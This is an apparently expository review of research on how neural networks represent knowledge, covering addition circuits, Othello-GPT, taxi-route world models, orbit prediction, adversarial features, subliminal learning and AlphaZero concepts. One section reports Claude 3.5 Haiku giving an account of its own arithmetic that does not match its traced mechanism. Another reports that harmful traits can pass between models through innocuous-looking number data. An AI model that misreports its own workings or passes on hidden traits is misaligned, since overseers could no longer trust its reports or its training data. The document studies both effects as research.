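In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found circular representations of numbers in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap around and the models learned it from general text. On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

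Kantamneni and Tegmark described the activations for a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of its angle on each of four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A straight line combined with one dial traces a helix, and they also called the version with four dials a helix. The numbers 37 and 47 have the same position on the first three dials because both end in 7. They are a tenth of a turn apart on the fourth dial and ten units apart on the line.

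The form is unusual, but it has features of human notation. A dial that turns once every ten numbers tracks the last digit in base ten, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are a kind of generalised helix.

To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers replaced the activations for one number in a problem with the values that the nine-quantity helix formula gives for another. In 52 + 21, for example, they might replace the activations for 52 with the formula's values for 37 and measure how much the score of 58, the answer to 37 + 21, goes up. In GPT-J, copying in the real activations for the replacement number raised the score of the new answer by 8.34 on average at the most responsive layer. The helix formula raised it by 7.21, a standard statistical summary of the activations by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled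 order had no such effect.

The statistical summary outperformed the formula on multiplying by 1.5, whole-number division by 5, and solving *x* − *a* = 0. So although the helix is well supported as the form in which these models hold numbers for addition, it is probably an incomplete account of how they represent numbers in general.

The evidence that the models add by the Clock method is weaker. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the helices for *a* and *b* to the final position of the prompt, where layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b* and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate how the model combines the two helices, and only suspect that it uses trigonometric identities. The helix for *a* + *b* also had less influence in Llama, the most accurate of the three models.

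Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on all four arithmetic operations, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". For each operation, they found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers. They plotted when each neuron was active and found simple patterns. For instance, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

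No single rule of this kind is enough to give the answer, but a few together can be. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, a second boosts results from 130 to 160, and a third boosts results ending in 8. The only result that all three boost is 158, which is the correct answer to 226 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

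They tested the idea by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which their rule applied, and by less on other problems. We would expect this partial drop if several rules support each answer. When the model made mistakes, the relevant rules were present, but their combined push towards the correct answer was slightly too weak.

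The two accounts may not conflict, since they may describe many of the same neurons in different terms. A neuron that responds to one part of the ten-dial will seem to follow a rule about the last digit, and one that responds to an arc of the hundred-dial will seem to follow a rule about a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled the activity of GPT-J's most important neurons as a combination of lines and waves, and these approximations preserved about 75% of the performance that the real values gave.

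The two groups disagree about how the pieces combine to produce the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model constructs a representation of the whole sum and then reads the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues think many independent rules each shift the scores slightly, and that wave-based features are only part of the mechanism. They concede that they defined the types of rule themselves, from patterns people can recognise, so their method could miss a less recognisable structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

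More recent work supports a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar methods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that use waves to compute a sum. The model also uses base-ten addition for cyclic concepts, such as the months. But to change the model's answer by altering the wave features, the researchers had to multiply the change by ten, which suggests that these features do not control the later computation alone.

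None of this settles whether the models are competent at addition. Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence depends on how general and flexible a method is, and they call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a method unlike ours cannot be general. By that standard, the rotation method is a real solution to modular addition, since it works for pairs outside the training data. A bag of heuristics is harder to judge. The next section covers whether one can take the place of a unified model.

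The internal form also affects which mistakes a model makes. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews Wen and colleagues' account of errors in large additions, such as ten-digit ones. In their model, the errors tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between one digit and the next. Someone who forgets to carry makes a similar mistake, but for a different reason.

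### When the model explains its own arithmetic

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, how it adds. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they compared its explanation with what they found inside the model using circuit tracing, a method that follows the influence of internal features on one another and on the output.

For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel paths in a language model. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Neither path is sufficient alone, but together they can determine the answer. If the first narrows it to the ten numbers from 88 to 97 and the second requires it to end in 5, only 95 remains. Nikankin and colleagues found similar ranges and last digits in other models.

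When asked how it added 36 and 59, the model said it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it is correct, but it doesn't match the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues traced. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but had to develop its own way of producing the answer during training.

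We shouldn't call the explanation a lie without evidence that the model has access to its own mechanism and misreports it. The explanation is still unreliable evidence about how the model works, because we would expect a model trained on human explanations to give a fluent one in human concepts, whatever form its internal representation takes. The example concerns one model producing an answer directly. A model that writes out the carrying step by step before answering may well use the written steps.

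### Features that are not single directions

The helix fits poorly with the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, introduced in the first section, in which each concept is represented by one direction and its strength. Specifying a position on a dial takes at least two numbers, and the strength of a single direction is only one number.

The days of the week and the months are another example. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange each set in a circle and use the circles in calculations with days and months. To find the day four days after Friday, a model could move four-sevenths of the way around the circle and arrive at Tuesday.

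A sparse autoencoder might describe the same activations with seven separate features, one for each day. Every feature would have an obvious name, and together they could reconstruct the activations well. But a list of seven features does not show that the days form a circle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. Researchers would have to examine the features' directions together to notice the circle that makes the calculation possible.

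A model can have waves in its activations without organising them usefully. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares how different language models represent numbers. All of them have periodic structure, but only some arrange it so that a linear classifier can separate the numbers into the corresponding groups. Whether a model does this depends on its training data, architecture and training procedure, and on how it divides text into pieces.

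How text was divided had a particularly clear effect on models trained only to add. If a long number is split into several pieces, the model has to calculate each piece of the answer as a remainder modulo 1,000, and it learns to represent numbers on circles. If each number is a single piece, the model can solve the task in more than one way, and the form it learns depends on the training procedure. An unfamiliar form can therefore result from an engineering choice as well as from the subject.

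### Black and white, mine and theirs

Sometimes a network holds knowledge in a simple form that looks complicated because of the researcher's labels. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Black and White take turns placing discs on 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

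Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. It never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. They tried to read the state of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes with the labels "black", "white" and "empty" did poorly, but more powerful, nonlinear probes succeeded. The network seemed to track the board in a rather complicated form.

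Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes could then read the board almost perfectly, so the information had been easy to extract all along.

A short calculation shows why the first labels failed. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it is the opponent's. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Suppose the network stores *m* and *t* as separate directions.

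| Player to move | Owner of disc | *t* | *m* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Theirs | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Mine | −1 | +1 | White |
| White | Theirs | −1 | −1 | Black |

The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = +1. A linear probe can only calculate a weighted sum, such as *um* + *vt* + *q*, and check whether it is above zero. The sums for the two black cases, *u* + *v* + *q* and −*u* − *v* + *q*, add up to 2*q*. So do the sums for the two white cases, −*u* + *v* + *q* and *u* − *v* + *q*. To classify all four cases correctly, the probe would need 2*q* to be positive for black and negative for white, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by calculating the product, but the network itself may never calculate it.

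"Mine" and "theirs" also suit the task better. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when we state it in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's. With fixed colours, the network would need one version of the rule for Black and another for White. The researchers had begun with fixed colours, as a spectator would, but Othello players understand both descriptions, so the content was never unfamiliar.

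A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher divided the cases differently from the network. A nonlinear probe's success does not show whether the encoding is complicated or is simple under other labels. Changing the labels can show this, but a researcher free to choose any labels could eventually find a match for almost anything, so Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also intervened on the network. When they pushed the activations for a square from "mine" towards "theirs", the network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

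## Can a system perform well without a unified model of its subject?

The addition rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models each cover only some cases, but together they usually produce the right answer. A whole system could conceivably work like this, using many partial rules without a single account of its subject. The alternative is a world model, an internal structure that mirrors the states of a domain and the rules by which they change. A street map is a simple example, since it shows where every turn leads and can be used for any journey.

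### Robots that did without a map

Roboticists of the 1980s commonly gave a robot a central model of its surroundings, which the sensors updated and a planning program used. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots built instead from layers, each of which connected sensing directly to action. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. The layers ran at the same time, and a higher one could override a lower one. If someone moved a chair, the robot had no map to correct and only needed to sense the chair when it got close. Brooks described this as using the world as its own model, and reported that the robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices.

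Critics often thought Brooks rejected every kind of representation. A historical review of his paper, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later reply that he rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but allowed partial models of the world.

The approach works best when the robot can sense everything relevant to its task. A robot that has to fetch a cup from another room, or avoid a corridor that somebody locked this morning, needs information about things it can't currently sense. Designers also had to build each layer by hand and make it work with the others. Brooks left open how many layers they could add before the interactions became too complex. The layered designs did not develop into machines that could plan a long journey or hold a conversation.

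Neural networks remove part of this obstacle, because training can produce thousands of partial rules that nobody has to write. But researchers have to find out whether a trained network has a map, whereas Brooks knew that his robots had none.

### Good directions from a bad street map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "north, east, east", each starting with the origin and destination. They trained separate transformers to predict the next direction in shortest routes, in "noisy" shortest routes based on randomly altered street lengths, and in random walks through the streets. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

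The networks gave very good directions. Nearly 100% of their predicted next turns were legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid for origin-destination pairs not seen in training. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could also recover the current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases.

However, a high score for legal next moves can be very weak evidence that a program tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, in which the players continue until the grid is full. A program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are so rarely full.

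Vafa and colleagues therefore devised two tests that cover longer continuations. Suppose one taxi goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both arrive at the same corner on their way to the same address. Any continuation open to one is open to the other, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both routes. The sequence compression test checks whether it does. If the taxis reach different corners, at least one continuation must be possible from one corner and impossible from the other, though the difference may only show up several turns later. The sequence distinction test checks whether the model reproduces these differences correctly. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces.

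They also introduced detours, replacing some of the network's chosen turns with random legal ones. It was always still possible to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
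| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The researchers then tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions. The map contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional mistakes could have caused this, they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to the real one.

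The compression test is strict. Two routes to the same place have no real differences to find, so a single disagreement counts as a complete failure for that pair. The low recall of the networks trained on shortest routes is also partly explained by their training, which taught them to avoid legal but wasteful turns. They would therefore miss many real differences even if they had learned the streets correctly.

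The failure with detours is harder to excuse. A taxi on a shortest route never doubles back, so the list of turns after a detour is unlike anything in the training data. But someone with a map could ignore the earlier turns and plan from the current corner, which the networks trained on shortest routes evidently could not do.

The random-walk network, however, failed half of the compression comparisons and still handled detours very well. Its training routes had included many strange turns. Training data also mattered in Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes transformers trained on Manhattan taxi rides to predict their own next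 internal state. They scored 0.71 on compression, the highest of the four training methods compared, and their reconstructed map was more consistent with the real one.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the geometry of its elliptical orbit. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse with a law of force that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns such a law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planetary positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be exact).

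To test whether the network had learned something like Newton's mechanics, they taught it a new task from a few examples and studied how it generalised. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to extend limited data in some ways and not others. If the network has a particular world model, it should generalise from the new examples in ways consistent with that model's states.

One of their simpler cases shows how this inductive bias probe works. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and the data record each move as right, left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the network a little further on 100 labelled examples, and ask it to label new sequences. If "right, stay" is labelled 1, a network that tracks position should also label "right, right, left"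 1.

They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels and calculate two scores. The first measures how consistently the network gives matching labels to sequences that end in the same position, and the second how well it separates sequences that end in different positions. Both are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer whose predicted moves had all been legal scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

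Unlike linear probes, the probe gives the same result whether a researcher describes Othello discs as black and white or as mine and theirs, because it depends only on which inputs share a state.

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. The researchers also trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton, this is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, including these two:

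*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

*F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

The first doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple comparison method the true states, the same search recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

The researchers included two known force values from each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to infer. Without these values, the task would have been unfair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows practically the same path whatever its mass, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. The researchers also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the formula recovered from it was still nonsense.

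The strange formulas probably just describe bad predictions. A search program will fit some formula to almost any numbers, whether or not the network uses that formula. The network could also have a unified model of another kind. If it represented orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did, it could predict positions perfectly without containing useful information about force. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must specify a candidate world model before they can use the probe. A low score counts against that candidate but doesn't rule out others.

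The researchers also tested whether networks trained on Othello treat different boards alike when they allow exactly the same legal moves, and the networks tended to do so. When one was trained to reconstruct the board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right, so it had kept the distinctions its original task required. Some of what the networks learned was also useful for other tasks. A transformer trained on Othello games learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started untrained.

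### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that behave identically but differ internally. Each network draws a single picture by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Researchers can also display the activity of each internal unit across all the points as a picture.

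One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. They chose their favourites from a set of 15, and the program randomly changed the networks behind them to produce the next set. Visitors followed whatever interested them, and over many generations this led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network, with the same layout and random starting weights, to reproduce the skull. They used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, and the resulting image looks the same as the original.

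In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and later units built on it. A single unit can create this symmetry by computing a bell curve such as e^(−*x*²), which has the same value at *x* = 3 and *x* = −3. Any unit whose inputs are all symmetric is then symmetric too. The evolved network used only 24 distinct internal patterns, while the trained network had many more. In the trained network, the left and right halves of the patterns did not match until the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches.

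The researchers also varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, the changes produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other. Their ideal is a "unified factored" representation, with one reusable piece for each concept and little interference between pieces.

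The Othello work showed that apparent disorder can come from the researcher's choice of description. Kumar and colleagues allowed for this by viewing the activations along other axes and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and the contrast between the networks remained.

The cause is less clear. The networks grew in different ways, and people had selected the evolved one's ancestors, perhaps favouring those that produced attractive variants. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which an evolutionary method given Picbreeder images as fixed targets produced more bloated networks than the originals, so the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent. Training also did little to make the network learn symmetry, because it supplied the correct colour at every point and left nothing to generalise to. The comparison between the evolved and trained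 networks is good evidence that networks can behave identically but be organised very differently, but weak evidence about what happens when a network must handle new cases.

### Does fragmentation disappear in larger models?

Each of these networks learned one narrow subject. A large language model encounters the same ideas in many settings, which could push it towards a more unified representation. The random-walk results suggest that variety in the data does help. In another example, from Kumar and colleagues, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 instead of 9 every time. GPT-4 gets such sums right whatever the objects are.

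They reply that a larger model might cover more cases with separate rules, just as the trained skull network gets every point right. They also expect fracture to persist at the frontiers of knowledge, where data are scarce. This is possible, but it means that better answers can never refute their hypothesis. Their behavioural evidence on newer models is thin. In three trials of each task, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. The tasks also differ in that the sentence has to remain grammatical.

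Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models more systematically in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The clues "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1, C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so a model should treat the same further statements as valid after either pair. The compression score measures how often a model does this. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating completely, but its compression score was only 0.21. The highest score among the eight models was 0.53.

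In 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. The prompt did not identify the values as forces. Multiplying each force by the squared distance from the sun would have given nearly the same number every time, but most of the models' predictions were poor. All three could presumably have stated Newton's law of gravitation, so being able to state a unified theory does not guarantee that a model will use it. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

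*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition method for numbers and months, which looks more like reuse than fracture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes a new term in the training objective, based on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input), that is intended to encourage unified factored representations. Despite this work, how fractured a whole large language model is remains an open question.

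### When is fragmentation a defect?

Noughts and crosses has 5,478 legal positions. A program that stores a good move for each of them in a table plays perfectly without representing what a line of three is. But like the table of bird species in the first section, this table is useless for anything it doesn't list, such as a position on a four-by-four board.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states that two representations can agree on all the observed data but disagree about the effects of an intervention. Fragmentation is therefore a defect if the system will face changes that its partial rules don't cover. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes are a clear example, since detours are common in cities.

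A system without a unified model can also fail to apply a correction to related tasks. If a street closes, someone with a map can cross it off and plan every later journey around it. A network that learned each journey separately might learn to avoid the street on one journey but continue to use it on the others. Researchers could measure this by training a model on one correction and counting the related tasks on which its answers change.

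A patchwork of separate rules or theories is sometimes just a different way of organising knowledge. Physicists use different theories for planets and for electrons, which works because they know where each one applies. Overlapping rules can also partly protect a system from damage, as they did when Nikankin and colleagues switched off one type of arithmetic rule.

The same network can be adequate for one purpose and defective for another. The taxi network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when detours replaced about half of its turns, which would be good enough for a passenger. But a street map recovered from it would include flyovers that don't exist.

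## Do machines use distinctions that people do not make?

The networks in the last two sections worked with remainders, street corners and the ownership of discs, which people also distinguish. Evidence that networks can use categories people lack comes from image classifiers, language models, chess programs and models of scientific data, and its quality varies widely. In each case, we also need to know whether people could learn the distinction if someone showed it to them.

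### Patterns too faint to see

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. For example, a picture may still look like a dog to people, but the network labels it a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that the alteration adds real information about cats, in a form people cannot see. Many researchers had regarded such mistakes as aberrations caused by the high dimension of the inputs or by chance patterns in the training data.

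"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary changes each image in the most damaging way allowed. Useful features that fail this second test are non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over other equally predictive patterns.

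An invisible change to an image can have a large effect if it is spread over many pixels. Each image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A simple detector could multiply each number by +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern and add up the results. If the numbers vary independently by about 50, the total typically varies by about 50 × √3072, or 2,800. Moving every number by 4 in the direction of the pattern shifts the total by 4 × 3,072, or 12,288, though a person would hardly see the difference.

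To test whether such patterns carry information, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs called "cat". The researchers then trained new networks on this collection and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels.

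| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog is labelled "cat" in training, a network that learned from what people can see would call the dogs in the test "cats" and get almost everything wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the faint patterns. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, because Gabriel Goh found that traces of visible features had leaked into it and could account for a little of the accuracy.

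Different networks also learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images, and the designs that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for another network.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn anything that carries over to normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", or blind spots in one particular set of weights, so fooling a network does not necessarily reveal a hidden feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are entangled with recognisable ones or are small parts of them, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are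 less useful than natural ones, because a network cannot learn good general representations from them alone.

The relabelling result still shows that classifiers can use patterns people don't notice. People could not learn these patterns by looking at the pictures, mainly because they can't see them. Bees see ultraviolet markings on flowers that people can't, but people understand the markings when a camera makes them visible. Researchers could similarly amplify the classifier's patterns and test whether people can learn to sort pictures by them. Ilyas and colleagues did not run this test, so their experiment leaves open whether the patterns are beyond human concepts or only beyond human vision.

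### Owls in a list of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a hidden signal in text. They gave a language model, the teacher, a liking for owls and had it produce sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". After removing any sequences that explicitly referred to the trait, they trained a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Harmful tendencies could also pass between models through data that looked harmless.

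Cloud and colleagues reported that this works only if the teacher and the student are built on the same base model. They gave a theoretical reason, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. Let the student start with weights *w*, and let the teacher have the slightly different weights *w* + Δ. On some input, let *g* be the list of numbers that give the effect of each weight on the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *g*·Δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. One small training step that makes the student copy the teacher changes its weights by

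η(*g*·Δ)*g*,

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply it by Δ in the same way and get η(*g*·Δ)², which is never negative. For example, if Δ = (1, 2) and *g* = (3, 1), then *g*·Δ = 5, the step is proportional to (15, 5), and its product with Δ is 25. The input can be about anything, including numbers. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its own *g* is different and the square disappears, so the step may go either way. The result concerns the weights as a whole, and doesn't guarantee that any one preference will transfer.

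A shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose starting weights and training data they could compare. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order, only 19% did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. When the two came from different model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

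Tang and colleagues also looked for what carries the signal. They counted how often a biased teacher began its sequences with each number, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. In Pythia models this kept 40–92% of the transfer, which means that some of the signal lay in how often the teacher chose certain numbers. In OLMo models it kept only 5–36%, and in earlier experiments with chat models, similar scrambling removed most of the effect.

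*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two other explanations. Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would write different things. Blank and colleagues found that instructing a teacher to love owls acts much like adding a fixed vector to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. The explanations may be compatible, since the first concerns the data and the second concerns what happens inside the student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that reduces the compute needed for training by adding a small set of adjustable weights to a model. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer without LoRA, which is evidence against the strongest form of that claim, that transfer requires LoRA.

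When Cloud and colleagues published their work in *Nature* in 2026, they still described the mechanism as unclear and the traits they tested as simple, according to Nature Asia.

The traits that a student model picks up from its teacher's numbers seem to be ones that people already recognise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested 30 favourite colours, the student often picked up a preference for colours similar to its teacher's favourite as well. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify the acquired trait by comparing the changes in the student's weights with directions for ordinary words.

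People don't distinguish between numbers written by an owl-loving teacher and numbers written by a neutral one. Where the two sets differ in how often certain numbers appear, a person could learn to tell them apart by counting. But that person would have no reason to connect the counts with owls, because the connection depends on the model's weights. It is also doubtful that the student has a concept of "owlish numbers". Training on the numbers changes its weights, but nobody has found an internal state that tracks this category and that the student uses. Subliminal learning is therefore better evidence about how hidden influences spread than about alien concepts.

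### Finding a chess idea in AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

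They represented a concept as a vector *v* in the space of the network's activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that the search preferred in a given position with an inferior line that it had also considered. If *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the two lines, the task is to

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ for every *t*.

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong along the preferred line as along the alternative at every step, and minimising ‖*v*‖₁ favours vectors with few non-zero entries. However, *v* = 0 satisfies the inequality as written and also minimises the norm, so a working version needs a further condition, such as a minimum gap between the two sides of the inequality.

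Suppose a layer has only two activations. The preferred line gives (2, 5), (3, 4) and (4, 6), and the inferior line gives (3, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 3). The vector (0, 1) meets the condition because the second activation is larger in the preferred line at every step (5, 4 and 6 against 1, 2 and 3). The vector (1, 0) fails at the first step, where 2 is less than 3. Whatever the second activation measures could then be a reason for preferring that line. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 activations, so many different vectors would fit a single pair of lines. They narrowed the choice by adding more inferior lines, which branched off at later moves. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

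The researchers concentrated on positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the usual rating system in chess, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. Because both versions are very strong players, an idea that separates them is unlikely to be elementary.

The search for vectors produced many candidates, and two filters removed most of them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it briefly on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. It improved considerably more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which suggests that the examples taught it something specific.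 This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and derived a set of basic directions from each. They then measured how accurately they could rebuild a concept vector from *k* directions of either kind:

novelty = (error with *k* human directions) − (error with *k* AlphaZero directions).

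They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score measures what happens in games, which is a rough guide to what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely play it, because opponents avoid the positions in which it works. The score would then be high for a concept that people already have. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is hard to establish, partly because describing a new concept in words will make it sound like an old one.

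### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

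| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

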